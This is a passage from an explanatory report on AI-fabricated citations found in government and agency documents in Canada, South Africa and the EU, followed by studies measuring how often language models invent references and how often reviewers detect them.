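One of them was Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing at the University of Northern British Columbia. Deloitte had listed her as a co-author of "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada". It cited the paper for the claim that financial incentives to join or stay "have inherent cost savings benefits", because they cost less than recruiting and training new staff. MacLeod's team had researched rural nursing but had never analysed cost-effectiveness and never had the financial data to do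 so.

Gail Tomblin Murphy, of Dalhousie University's nursing school, said that a paper listing her as an author, on "the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", does not exist. She had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors. Deloitte cited the paper to claim that local recruitment is "typically the most cost-effective strategy", since it avoids relocation packages and reduces turnover.

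Deloitte also wrote that researchers had "found" higher workloads and stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic. The reference, on page 207, linked to an article on a different subject on the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* website. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper. A link check like the one in Australia would have found nothing wrong, because the page opened. The fourth false citation concerned virtual care (appointments by phone or video).

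Deloitte's claim about respiratory therapists was uncontroversial, as Brake noted, and the plan would lose little without it. The claims about money matter more. A local recruit presumably needs no relocation package, but showing that local recruitment is usually the *most* cost-effective option requires figures for wages, training and turnover. A government choosing between local and overseas recruits would want those figures, and the citation implied that somebody had worked them out.

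The titles of the two cost-effectiveness papers also match Deloitte's sentences closely. Real papers seldom fit a consultant's argument so neatly, and a model asked to find support for a sentence tends to produce a title that repeats it. So someone probably wrote the claims first and then asked a chatbot for sources. If so, the problem began before the formatting stage, because the writer made the claims without having a study to cite.

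### What Deloitte admitted, and what the contract required

Deloitte Canada responded through an unnamed spokesperson on Tuesday 25 November. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm denied using AI to write the plan but conceded that AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It took responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and stood by its recommendations. Deloitte's Australian firm had taken longer to admit using AI.

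The phrase "to support a small number of research citations" could describe someone tidying references that the team already had, or someone asking a chatbot to find studies. In the first case, the team should be able to produce the real paper behind each false citation. MacLeod's reply makes that unlikely for the retention study, since her team never did such research, though other people could have written the original. Deloitte has not named the tool, the staff who used it or the citations it was used for.

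The health department first had Deloitte check its own work. According to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*, Deloitte accepted that the four citations were incorrect and promised to review all the others and report back to the government. By March 2026 the firm had revised the plan with what it again called a small number of corrections. It did not say publicly whether it had found other evidence for the two claims about cost. The department has not published the results of the review, and there is no sign that it commissioned an outside check like the one the education department had ordered.

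The department's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no provisions on whether or how the firm could use AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026), which drew on a copy obtained through an access request. The omission is understandable, because the province invited bids before ChatGPT existed and signed only a few months after its release. The work then continued for two years while AI tools became common in offices, and there is no evidence that either side raised the subject. It is not publicly known whether the contract required Deloitte to verify its sources. The firm would have been responsible for false references whatever tool had produced them, but a clause on AI might have prompted someone to ask about its use.

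The province has since begun requiring bidders to declare their use of AI. In March 2026 the department was still considering whether to seek compensation, whereas Australia had received a partial refund within months.

Almost nothing is publicly known about who drafted the plan. The province's accounting regulator established only that none of its members had taken part. It declined to investigate because the contract was with a Deloitte company not registered with it.

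### The forecasting model as a defence

By August 2026 the health department had narrowed its defence of the plan. A spokesperson told Brake (*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, 2026) that the plan's long-term value lay in its "occupational forecasting model", and that the false citations "identified in the report summary" had not affected that model.

This is plausible. A model of this kind estimates how many workers of each type the province will have and need. It would depend mainly on staff records, population figures and assumptions about how many people retire or leave. None of the three false papers that Brake described looks like a source for those numbers. But some assumptions about staff turnover could have come from published research, and the department has not released anything that would let outsiders check where Deloitte got them.

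The defence also covers less than the department's first one. In November the department had relayed Deloitte's assurance that all its findings and conclusions stood. Now it was defending a forecast. A government can use a forecast to estimate how many nurses it will lack, but not to decide whether to spend money on bonuses, local training or recruitment abroad. Deloitte had cited papers that did not exist on those questions. It is also hard to see how errors in a "report summary" could include a citation on page 207, unless the department uses that name for the whole written document.

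### "Approved by" the minister, her deputy and Deloitte

Internal emails released to The Independent show that the department also consulted Deloitte on what to tell the press. The department was due to answer Brake's questions on 20 November 2025, two days before the first story. An hour before the deadline, a communications officer sent colleagues a draft statement, marked underneath as "approved by" Lela Evans, the health minister; John McGrath, the deputy minister; and "Deloitte".

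Within the hour the same officer wrote again to say that Deloitte had requested "a small edit" and that the deputy minister suggested a change of wording. The department sent Brake nothing that day. In the next email, Steve Outhouse, a political consultant then advising the government, circulated an "approved statement". A couple of hours later, almost a day after the deadline, another official reported that Evans "was not comfortable" with it and had written her own. The department gave that version to the press.

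In 2026 the department said it had consulted Deloitte "only to confirm the timeline of the review", so that this part of the statement would be accurate. This could be true, since the released statement did mention Deloitte's review of the citations, and a press officer might write "approved by" after checking one fact with the firm. But the note lists Deloitte alongside the minister and deputy minister without any such limit, and a reader of the email would have thought that the firm had cleared the whole text.

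The deleted passages could show which account is right, but the government withheld the drafts as advice to a public body. For the line that seems to contain Deloitte's edit, it used a different exemption, which covers the early disclosure of a project as well as financial harm to an outside party. Releasing a timetable for a review might count as early disclosure, so the choice of exemption does not disprove the department's explanation.

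Jim Dinn, leader of the province's New Democratic Party, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Deloitte had an interest in how serious the errors sounded, and the department was about to decide whether to ask for money back. Australian officials had refused even to approve Deloitte's own press statement, while the Newfoundland officials seem to have treated the firm as a partner in answering questions about its own mistakes. Their final statement was Evans's, however, and nothing in the released emails shows that Deloitte approved it.

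The emails also show that a recorded approval can mean little. The officer listed Evans as having approved a statement that she did not want to send a day later. She may have agreed to the first draft but objected to other people's edits, while her approval stayed on record. Or someone may have recorded her approval before she had read the draft closely. The statement was only about a paragraph long, and the 526-page health plan would have taken far more work to review.

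## Official admissions: South Africa's draft AI policy and the EU cybersecurity agency's reports

In Newfoundland and Labrador, the people involved gave conflicting explanations for the false references. Three other public bodies admitted their errors. In April 2026, South Africa's communications department withdrew a draft national policy on AI, and the country's Home Affairs department deleted the reference list from a white paper on immigration. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, edited the references in a report on cyber threats. All three linked the errors to AI, but as far as the public record shows, none has released the drafts or prompts that would reveal how they arose.

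### The draft AI policy's path through Cabinet

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted the AI policy. It proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and an AI Ethics Board, according to the technology news site TechCentral. The draft had entered the Cabinet's approval process by February 2026, when the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the government to publish it for comment in March.

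South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft AI policy on 25 March, "combined with" a special sitting on 1 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news agency. The department published the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

The draft therefore went from the officials who wrote it, presumably through the department's management, to the minister's office and the Cabinet. This took several weeks, so a last-minute rush is a less convincing excuse here than it would have been for Deloitte's Australian report.

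### At least six false references out of 67

The draft had 86 pages and 67 references. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the news site News24 reported the next day that at least six of the references were fictitious.

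With help from Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, News24's journalists searched Google Scholar and wrote to journals. They found two kinds of fabricated citation, which Stuff describes as articles in journals that do not exist and articles that real journals never published. According to TechCentral, editors at *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy* confirmed that their journals had never published the work cited.

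One of these articles was "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa", supposedly by M. Smith and R. Mahomed. The reference gave a year, a volume, an issue and a page range in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Louise Simpson, the journal's managing editor, replied that it had not published "an article with that title or by that combination of authors" in any issue, according to a copy of News24's story in the AI Incident Database. Her reply also rules out a real article by the same pair in that journal under a garbled title.

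At least six of the 67 references were false. Some entries were submissions to the government's own inquiry or did not claim to be academic articles, and News24 could not establish the exact number of false ones. Even if only six were false, someone who looked up ten references at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Sixteen days from publication to withdrawal

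The department at first said it was reviewing the discrepancies but that they did not affect the draft's substance, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467*. Deloitte and the White House had used the same defence.

Malatsi withdrew the draft policy on Sunday 26 April, 16 days after its publication and the day after News24's story. In a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken (2026) reprinted, he said internal questions had confirmed that the draft cited fictitious sources. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification." He also promised "consequence management", South African officials' term for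 holding staff to account, for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

Malatsi's department had confirmed that the sources were fictitious, but he described AI only as the most plausible explanation. Outsiders had reached the same conclusion from the references alone.

The legal withdrawal took much longer. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, announced on 5 June that the Cabinet had approved it. In the remarks quoted in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she spoke of a "rework" without mentioning false references. Malatsi's notice appeared in the Gazette and took effect on 12 June, two days after the public comment period ended. The notice, as quoted by ITWeb, gives no reason for the withdrawal, so someone who reads only the Gazette won't learn that the draft cited articles that do not exist.

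### What the department told parliament

On 26 May, Malatsi and his officials appeared before the parliamentary committee that oversees the department. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general (its most senior official), gave two partial explanations.

One concerned ChatGPT. Two officials the department had suspended in April later acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used to edit the draft policy, and nobody had disclosed this during drafting. The other concerned a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. Jordan-Dyani said the references "emanate" from it, but when the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references in the South African policy had come from the Chilean document, she would not confirm it and pointed to the continuing investigation.

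Some of the false references may have come from the Chilean document. It may already have contained false references, or a human or machine translator may have turned its Spanish titles into English ones that no catalogue contains. The Smith and Mahomed references are poorly explained by this, because a Chilean paper would have little reason to cite an article about social justice in South Africa or one in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. A chatbot asked to adapt foreign material for South African readers could easily have produced both, but then the error would have come from the chatbot rather than the Chilean document. The department has not published the document or said which references came from it.

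Asked by an MP, Malatsi conceded that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. Drafters sometimes warn that some references are unverified, but nobody had warned his office or told it about any use of AI.

He returned to the subject at a government technology conference in September, saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. An article published that week, Whitehead (2026), quotes the rest of his account in its headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The remarks suggest that the minister's office examined the policy's content closely over several drafts but did not check the reference list. Officials elsewhere probably did the same, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

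Malatsi put much of the blame on the failure to disclose the use of AI. He told the committee that the department lacked systems for detecting undeclared use, and that this had left it "vulnerable". A disclosure would have given the department's reviewers a reason to be suspicious, but they could have checked the references without one. News24's journalists did so by searching for the articles and asking the editors, which required no special system.

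### The investigation and the missing redraft

The members of parliament complained that the department had concentrated on its remedies at the hearing and skipped over what had happened. Some feared that the two suspended officials would become scapegoats for poor oversight. Malatsi agreed that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Jordan-Dyani denied looking for scapegoats and stressed that a precautionary suspension, which keeps staff away from work during an investigation, is not a finding of guilt.

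Her department had appointed an investigating officer and chairs for the disciplinary hearings, which she expected to begin within weeks, and it aimed to finish within 60 days. The investigation was still open on 12 June, and as far as the public record shows, the department had not announced an outcome by early December 2026. It has not named the two officials or described their jobs. Malatsi had promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance as well as drafting, but it is not publicly known whether either official, or anyone else, was responsible for checking the draft.

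In May, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven outside experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand. Its members advise without pay, and their tasks include assessing the evidence and references behind the new policy. Department officials still draft the policy. When an MP asked whether the government had the expertise to lead such work itself, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

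In May, the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By the end of October, the date had slipped to March at the earliest, and the public will not see the text until the Cabinet has approved it (Whitehead, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

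This repeats the order of events that failed the first time, when outside readers found the false references within about two weeks of publication, after the Cabinet had already approved the draft. Outside readers will again see the draft last, so any earlier check of the new references depends on the panel and the department.

### A reference list that the text never used

On 30 April, four days after Malatsi's withdrawal, Home Affairs admitted to a similar problem in its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. Cabinet had approved the paper on 3 April, according to TechCentral. News24 had checked this paper too and found that 102 of its 148 references were "completely fake", in allAfrica's words.

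That description is probably too sweeping. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) lists the kinds of fault News24 found. Some works did not exist, and some reports credited to international institutions had links to pages that do not exist. Several references were altered citations, with a real title but the wrong author and date. If News24's count is right, a reader who picked three references at random had a 97% chance of getting at least one that was faulty.

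The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* reports that, in a first internal review, the references appeared to have been generated and attached "after the fact", since the body of the white paper does not cite them. The department withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper, which it said came out of public consultation and work between departments.

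If this is correct, removing the references takes no evidence away from the policy. It also means that a reviewer could have noticed something odd without looking anything up, since the text never mentions any of the 148 works on the list.

"After the fact" is ambiguous, however. Someone may have added the list after the text was finished but before the Cabinet saw it, in which case ministers approved a white paper with the false references. Or someone may have added it after 3 April, in which case the Cabinet approved one document and the department published another, much as the co-chairs of Newfoundland's Education Accord suspect happened to them. The department left this question to an independent inquiry.

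The department suspended a chief director in the unit responsible and a director involved in the drafting, so the suspensions in this case reached at least one manager. It also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither the disciplinary outcome nor the results of that review appear to be public.

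### ENISA's broken links

ENISA's yearly survey of cyber threats is a different sort of document because its readers are expected to use the sources. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mostly from public sources, and promised to cite primary sources in footnotes "as much as possible". Most footnotes are web addresses with no author or title.

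The report, published in October 2025, names eight ENISA staff as authors, along with the strategic communications team of the EU's diplomatic service. It thanks three groups for "feedback and validation": the member states' liaison officers, the network of national teams that respond to cyber incidents, and members of ENISA's partnership programme. The EU's aviation safety agency and industry groups for finance and rail also sent comments. The report does not explain what validation involved or name the person who approved publication. These readers knew the subject well and probably focused on whether the report described the threats correctly.

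Christian Dietrich, a professor at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, and his fellow researchers there thought that many passages in an ENISA report sounded inconclusive, so they clicked on the links to the sources. In one of two ENISA reports with false sources, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relied on a Der Spiegel investigation. The second report had appeared in November.

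Dead links alone are weak evidence of AI use, but the researchers found stronger evidence in one of them. It supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and the address contained the name APT29. Many security firms use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and would be expected to use its own term. Someone copying the address from a browser would not have changed the name, but a language model generating a likely address could well choose the more common one.

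"All it would have taken was one click," Dietrich said. One click on a random footnote would have had about a 5% chance of finding a faulty one, and 13 clicks would have had about a 50% chance. Thirteen clicks is still very little work, and software can test every link automatically. Most of ENISA's sources had links, unlike the invented books in the Australian report, so checking them would have exposed many of the errors.

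### "Minor editorial revisions"

ENISA told Der Spiegel that it took responsibility for the "deficiencies". It attributed them to "human errors" and said AI had been used for "minor editorial revisions".

This could be true. If an author pasted a paragraph with its footnotes into a chatbot and asked for smoother English, the chatbot would have to write out the web addresses again and could change a few of them. The 26 footnotes would then be altered citations of pages that somebody at ENISA had read. But they could equally be addresses that a chatbot supplied for sentences without a source, which few people would call a minor revision. The researchers' complaint that passages were inconclusive fits the second possibility a little better, though badly edited prose can also read that way.

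Readers could check ENISA's account if the agency published the original address next to each corrected one. If nearly all the replacements lead to pages that closely match the broken addresses, the account is probably right. Instead, the corrected report has a log on its last numbered page with two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, which both read "References edited". The log does not give the number of changes or the reason for them, the methodology section does not mention AI, and the cover is still dated October 2025.

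### Withdrawal, deletion and correction

South Africa's communications department withdrew its whole draft AI policy over at least six false references out of 67, while Home Affairs kept its white paper even though News24 had faulted 102 of 148. Home Affairs had an argument for keeping it, since the paper's text did not cite the reference list. A draft still open for comment was also easier to withdraw than a policy the Cabinet had adopted, and false references from a chatbot were more embarrassing in a policy on the responsible use of AI.

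Withdrawing a document is the clearest signal to readers, because they don't have to work out which passages are still reliable. But South Africa's withdrawal also discarded the sound parts of the draft, and the country will have no national AI policy until well into 2027. Withdrawing ENISA's survey of nearly 5,000 incidents over 26 footnotes would have been excessive.

Home Affairs deleted the reference list, which removed the false information but also the means of checking anything else in the white paper. About 46 of the references may have been good. A reader who downloads the white paper without seeing the department's statement would not know the paper once had a reference list.

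Correction is the most useful response when it is done openly. The White House replaced its false citations within hours without noting the change. ENISA's log is better because it at least shows that the references changed and in which months. But someone who had relied on the October version could not tell from the log whether the footnote they used had changed. They would also want to know whether the new source is the one the author originally read or one found later to fit the sentence. In Australia, such answers became public only because the department released its correspondence with Deloitte.

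None of these publishers issued a correction notice like those a scientific journal might attach to an article, listing the old reference, the new one and any change to the claim. Such a notice would have been easy to produce, because whoever made the corrections must already have had most of that information.

### What an admission proves about the cause

An institution's admission that its references were false is credible because it has no obvious reason to invent such a failure. Its account of how the failure happened should be treated with more caution. ENISA had an interest in playing down its use of AI. South Africa's communications department had an interest in attributing the problem to two officials and a foreign document, although Malatsi, to his credit, went beyond that explanation.

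The admissions also differ in how directly the speaker knew the facts. In April, Malatsi was making an inference from the references. By May, Jordan-Dyani had much stronger evidence, because the two officials had said that ChatGPT had been used. But her account was secondhand, and they had admitted only to its use in editing. This does not prove that the editing produced the false references, which may already have been in the policy, as her remarks about the Chilean document imply.

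As with the Education Accord, comparing drafts could resolve this by showing whether the six references were in the document before the ChatGPT session. The department should have these drafts. Jordan-Dyani told the committee in May that the department had already identified where the references came from and would communicate the outcome.

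## Measurements and experiments: how often models invent citations and how often checkers notice

The cases in Australia, North America, South Africa and the European Union show that a false reference can get past everyone who handles a report, but they don't show how likely that is. Researchers have studied parts of that question separately. Some have counted the citations that language models invent or the false ones that get published, and others have tested how people respond to a machine's advice. Most studied academic papers or laboratory tasks rather than government reports.

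### How often models invent citations

The best-known figures are from 2023 and describe models that few people still use. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%.

Later models still invented many references when they could not search the web. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (late 2025), Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, one of the models behind the in-house chatbot that Deloitte used in Australia, for reviews of research on three mental disorders. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 citations (20%). The rate was 6% for major depression but 28–29% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which are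 less familiar topics.

Two larger studies used software to look up the references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* examined almost 70,000 citations produced by ten models without web search. It counted a citation as fabricated if no record in three scholarly databases matched its title, authors and year closely enough. Fabrication rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (49%). A web search for 75 of the citations counted as fabricated found that eight were real, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

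Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only titles. They asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 computer science references at a time, and found fabrication rates between 14% and 95%. Two models appeared in both studies. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 29% of its citations in the first study and 14% in the second, while Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 34% and 46%. A model's fabrication rate therefore depends heavily on the subject, the prompt and how fabrications are counted.

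Giving the models web search made no consistent difference in Xu and colleagues' test. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found much lower rates in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, but they counted web addresses instead of bibliographic references. They treated an address as invented if it returned an error and the Internet Archive had never saved a copy of the page. By that measure, 3–13% of the addresses from ten systems with web search were invented. Google's "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's equivalent invented 3.5% of its addresses.

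These percentages can be too high or too low. A real page that the Internet Archive never saved counts as invented, and a working link counts as good even if the page has nothing to do with the claim.

None of these studies tested the models on sale in late 2026, which may do better. But the official reports came out between May 2025 and April 2026, so their drafters probably used models of about the same generation as those tested. The tasks are less certain to match, because the researchers asked for new sources, whereas Deloitte says its Australian team asked a chatbot to complete and format citations from an existing list.

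### False references in published papers

Published papers contain a much smaller share of false references, because authors don't use everything a chatbot suggests and editors reject some of what they submit. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited medical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team started with 2,471,758 open-access papers and 125.6 million references. They kept the 97.1 million references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and checked each against its PubMed record. If the details did not match, they searched for the title in four databases.

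Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

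The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it labelled fabricated were probably false alarms. As noted in Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. It may have missed many, because it excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and a nonexistent article has no identifier of its own.

To avoid judging references one by one, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took 111 million references from four archives of papers and measured the share whose titles they could not find in any index. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes had made some titles untraceable even before ChatGPT, so the researchers subtracted that earlier share and attributed the rest to language models. By August 2025 this excess was between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the archive. They estimated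 that the four archives would gain about 147,000 false references in 2025.

Both teams studied PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Zhao and colleagues put the excess there at 0.27% of references, or roughly 14 false references per 100 papers at about 51 references per paper. The Columbia team's figure for the end of 2025 is about 0.5 per 100 papers, less than a twentieth as many. The Columbia method probably misses many false references, and Zhao and colleagues' method may count references that became untraceable for reasons unrelated to AI. But both teams found a steep rise from the middle of 2024.

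A count of fabricated citations can also be wrong by many times the true number. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. In November he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. İlter explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) that his first program garbled many references when it read them from PDF files. None of the 939 citations it labelled "phantoms" was fabricated. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

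The most reliable counts come from researchers who used software to find suspicious references and then checked them by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops. They confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 0.28% of the papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025. Only a tenth of the papers their software flagged contained such a reference.

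Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found untraceable or badly altered citations in 604 of them (1.07%). The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Some of those years predate ChatGPT, and one of their examples is a 2022 paper that cites a conference article missing from the conference's proceedings. A false reference therefore does not prove AI use, though it became a stronger sign of it as the rate rose.

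Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references their software had passed and found that none were invalid. However, finding no errors in a sample of 400 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Among 2.2 million references, that would mean as many as about 16,000 missed errors, compared with the 739 they found.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports on a sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, ranked the publications by risk, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22 the flagged references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear. The 65 make up about 1.6% of the sample, but the true share is probably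 higher because nobody checked the rest by hand.

### What expert reviewers notice

Peer reviewers, like the officials and outside experts who read a draft report, are there to judge the argument. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. It found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

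Counts of accepted papers with non-existent references don't show how often reviewers caught the problem, because they exclude rejected papers. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026), reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the submissions that contained them. A final check with software and human experts then found more than 100 papers with such references among those already accepted.

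Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) into journals and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there in the published versions. This result has the same limitation, because the sample excluded preprints that journals had turned down. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share of them. The two findings are compatible if journals tend to reject papers with false references but seldom correct the references in papers they accept.

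Editors can find many false references when they look for them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told *Nature* that she had rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because they contained false references. She uses plagiarism software to pick out odd references and checks them by hand, which she did not do before 2025.

Most reviewers apparently do not check references thoroughly. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of the 30 people who answered as reviewers said they did not. The sample is small, and the real share could be higher because people may overstate their diligence in surveys. One reviewer interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had "no impression" of any guidelines for reviewing citations. Perhaps nobody had assigned the task, as with the British guidance for civil servants.

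### Experiments on trusting a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead people to accept wrong advice, as when a drafter pastes in a chatbot's false reference, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The experiments below mostly concern labels, diagnoses or identifications, so they apply to reference lists only by analogy.

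Effort seems to affect whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Correcting a false reference takes much more work than correcting a label, because someone has to find a real source and may have to rewrite the sentence.

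The evidence on fluency is more limited. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. This suggests that a smooth draft could make a reviewer overconfident, though the researchers measured learning, not how well people detect errors.

Results are mixed on whether time pressure makes people accept more bad advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the effect may depend on the task.

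Professionals doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine earlier studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found a much weaker effect or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, and in both groups the rate of wrongly switching to the AI's answer was below 10%.

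These results may not apply to government departments, even though their officials are professionals, because the experts in these studies were doing a task they saw as their job. The NeurIPS reviewers were experts too, but they probably saw their job as judging the research, not the bibliography.

These experiments tested how people react to a machine, not to a colleague's sign-off. The closest evidence on earlier approval comes from Xu and colleagues, who found 16 conference papers that cited a real article on image recognition under the same wrong title. Sixteen groups of authors are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. They probably copied the reference from one another or from a common database, and trusted it because it was already in print. In the same survey, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made references without checking them.

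Warnings and similar measures have had some effect in experiments. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites a German study in which evaluators gave lower ratings to identical texts when a label said that AI had written them, but lower ratings don't show that the evaluators checked any sources. *Trusting the Tool* covers other experiments, in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to reach their own decision first. This is hard to apply to references, because a reviewer has no prior opinion on whether a particular article exists.

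A general rule may not be enough. ACL already required authors to verify every citation, but more than 100 accepted papers contained citations their authors had not verified.

### The odds of a spot check

A department that will not check every reference can check a sample. Suppose a report has n references, of which k are fabricated, and an official picks m of them at random and looks them up. The chance of finding at least one fabricated reference is

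1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m references from all n, and C(n−k, m) is the number of ways to choose m from only the genuine ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that the sample contains no fabricated references.

The table applies this formula to four of the official reports. The totals for South Africa's draft policy and ENISA's report are also in Tech Policy Press.

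| Report | References | Known to be false | Chance if 10 checked | Chance if 20 checked | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report | 522 | 7 | 13% | 24% | 181 |
| ENISA threat report | 492 | 26 | 42% | 67% | 53 |
| Newfoundland's Education Accord | about 450 | 15 | 29% | 50% | 81 |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 67 | 6 | 64% | 89% | 26 |

An official who spent a morning checking references would probably have found false ones in the South African draft. In the US report, an official would have had to check 49 references to have an even chance of finding a false one.

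The calculation assumes that the checker picks references at random. Someone who checks the footnotes in order may do much worse. The four false references in the US report that NOTUS described in detail were footnotes 370, 420, 521 and 522, so an official who checked the first 369 would have found none of them.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fabricated reference in the sample. If the checker accepts half of them as obscure but genuine, the chance of catching at least one by checking 20 references in the US report falls from 24% to about 13%. For most of these reports, though, the known totals are minimums, and any further false references would make catching one more likely. The 26 faulty footnotes in ENISA's report may include altered addresses of real pages, which a checker would notice but might not recognise as a sign of AI use.

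An official who checks 20 randomly chosen references and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that most of the list is real, but some references may still be fabricated. If 71 of the 522 references in the US report had been false, a random sample of 20 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

Checkers can improve their odds of finding a fabricated citation by choosing which references to check. In Xu and colleagues' test of 13 models, 28% of the citations dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Recent references are therefore a better use of a checker's time than old ones. The Australian books and articles that did not exist had no links, so references without links would also be worth checking.

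### Checking every reference by hand or with software

Checking every reference removes the sampling problem. Assuming each reference takes five minutes, one person would need 43.5 hours to check the 522 in the US report and less than six hours for the 67 in the South African draft. That is little time compared with the months or years some of these reports took.

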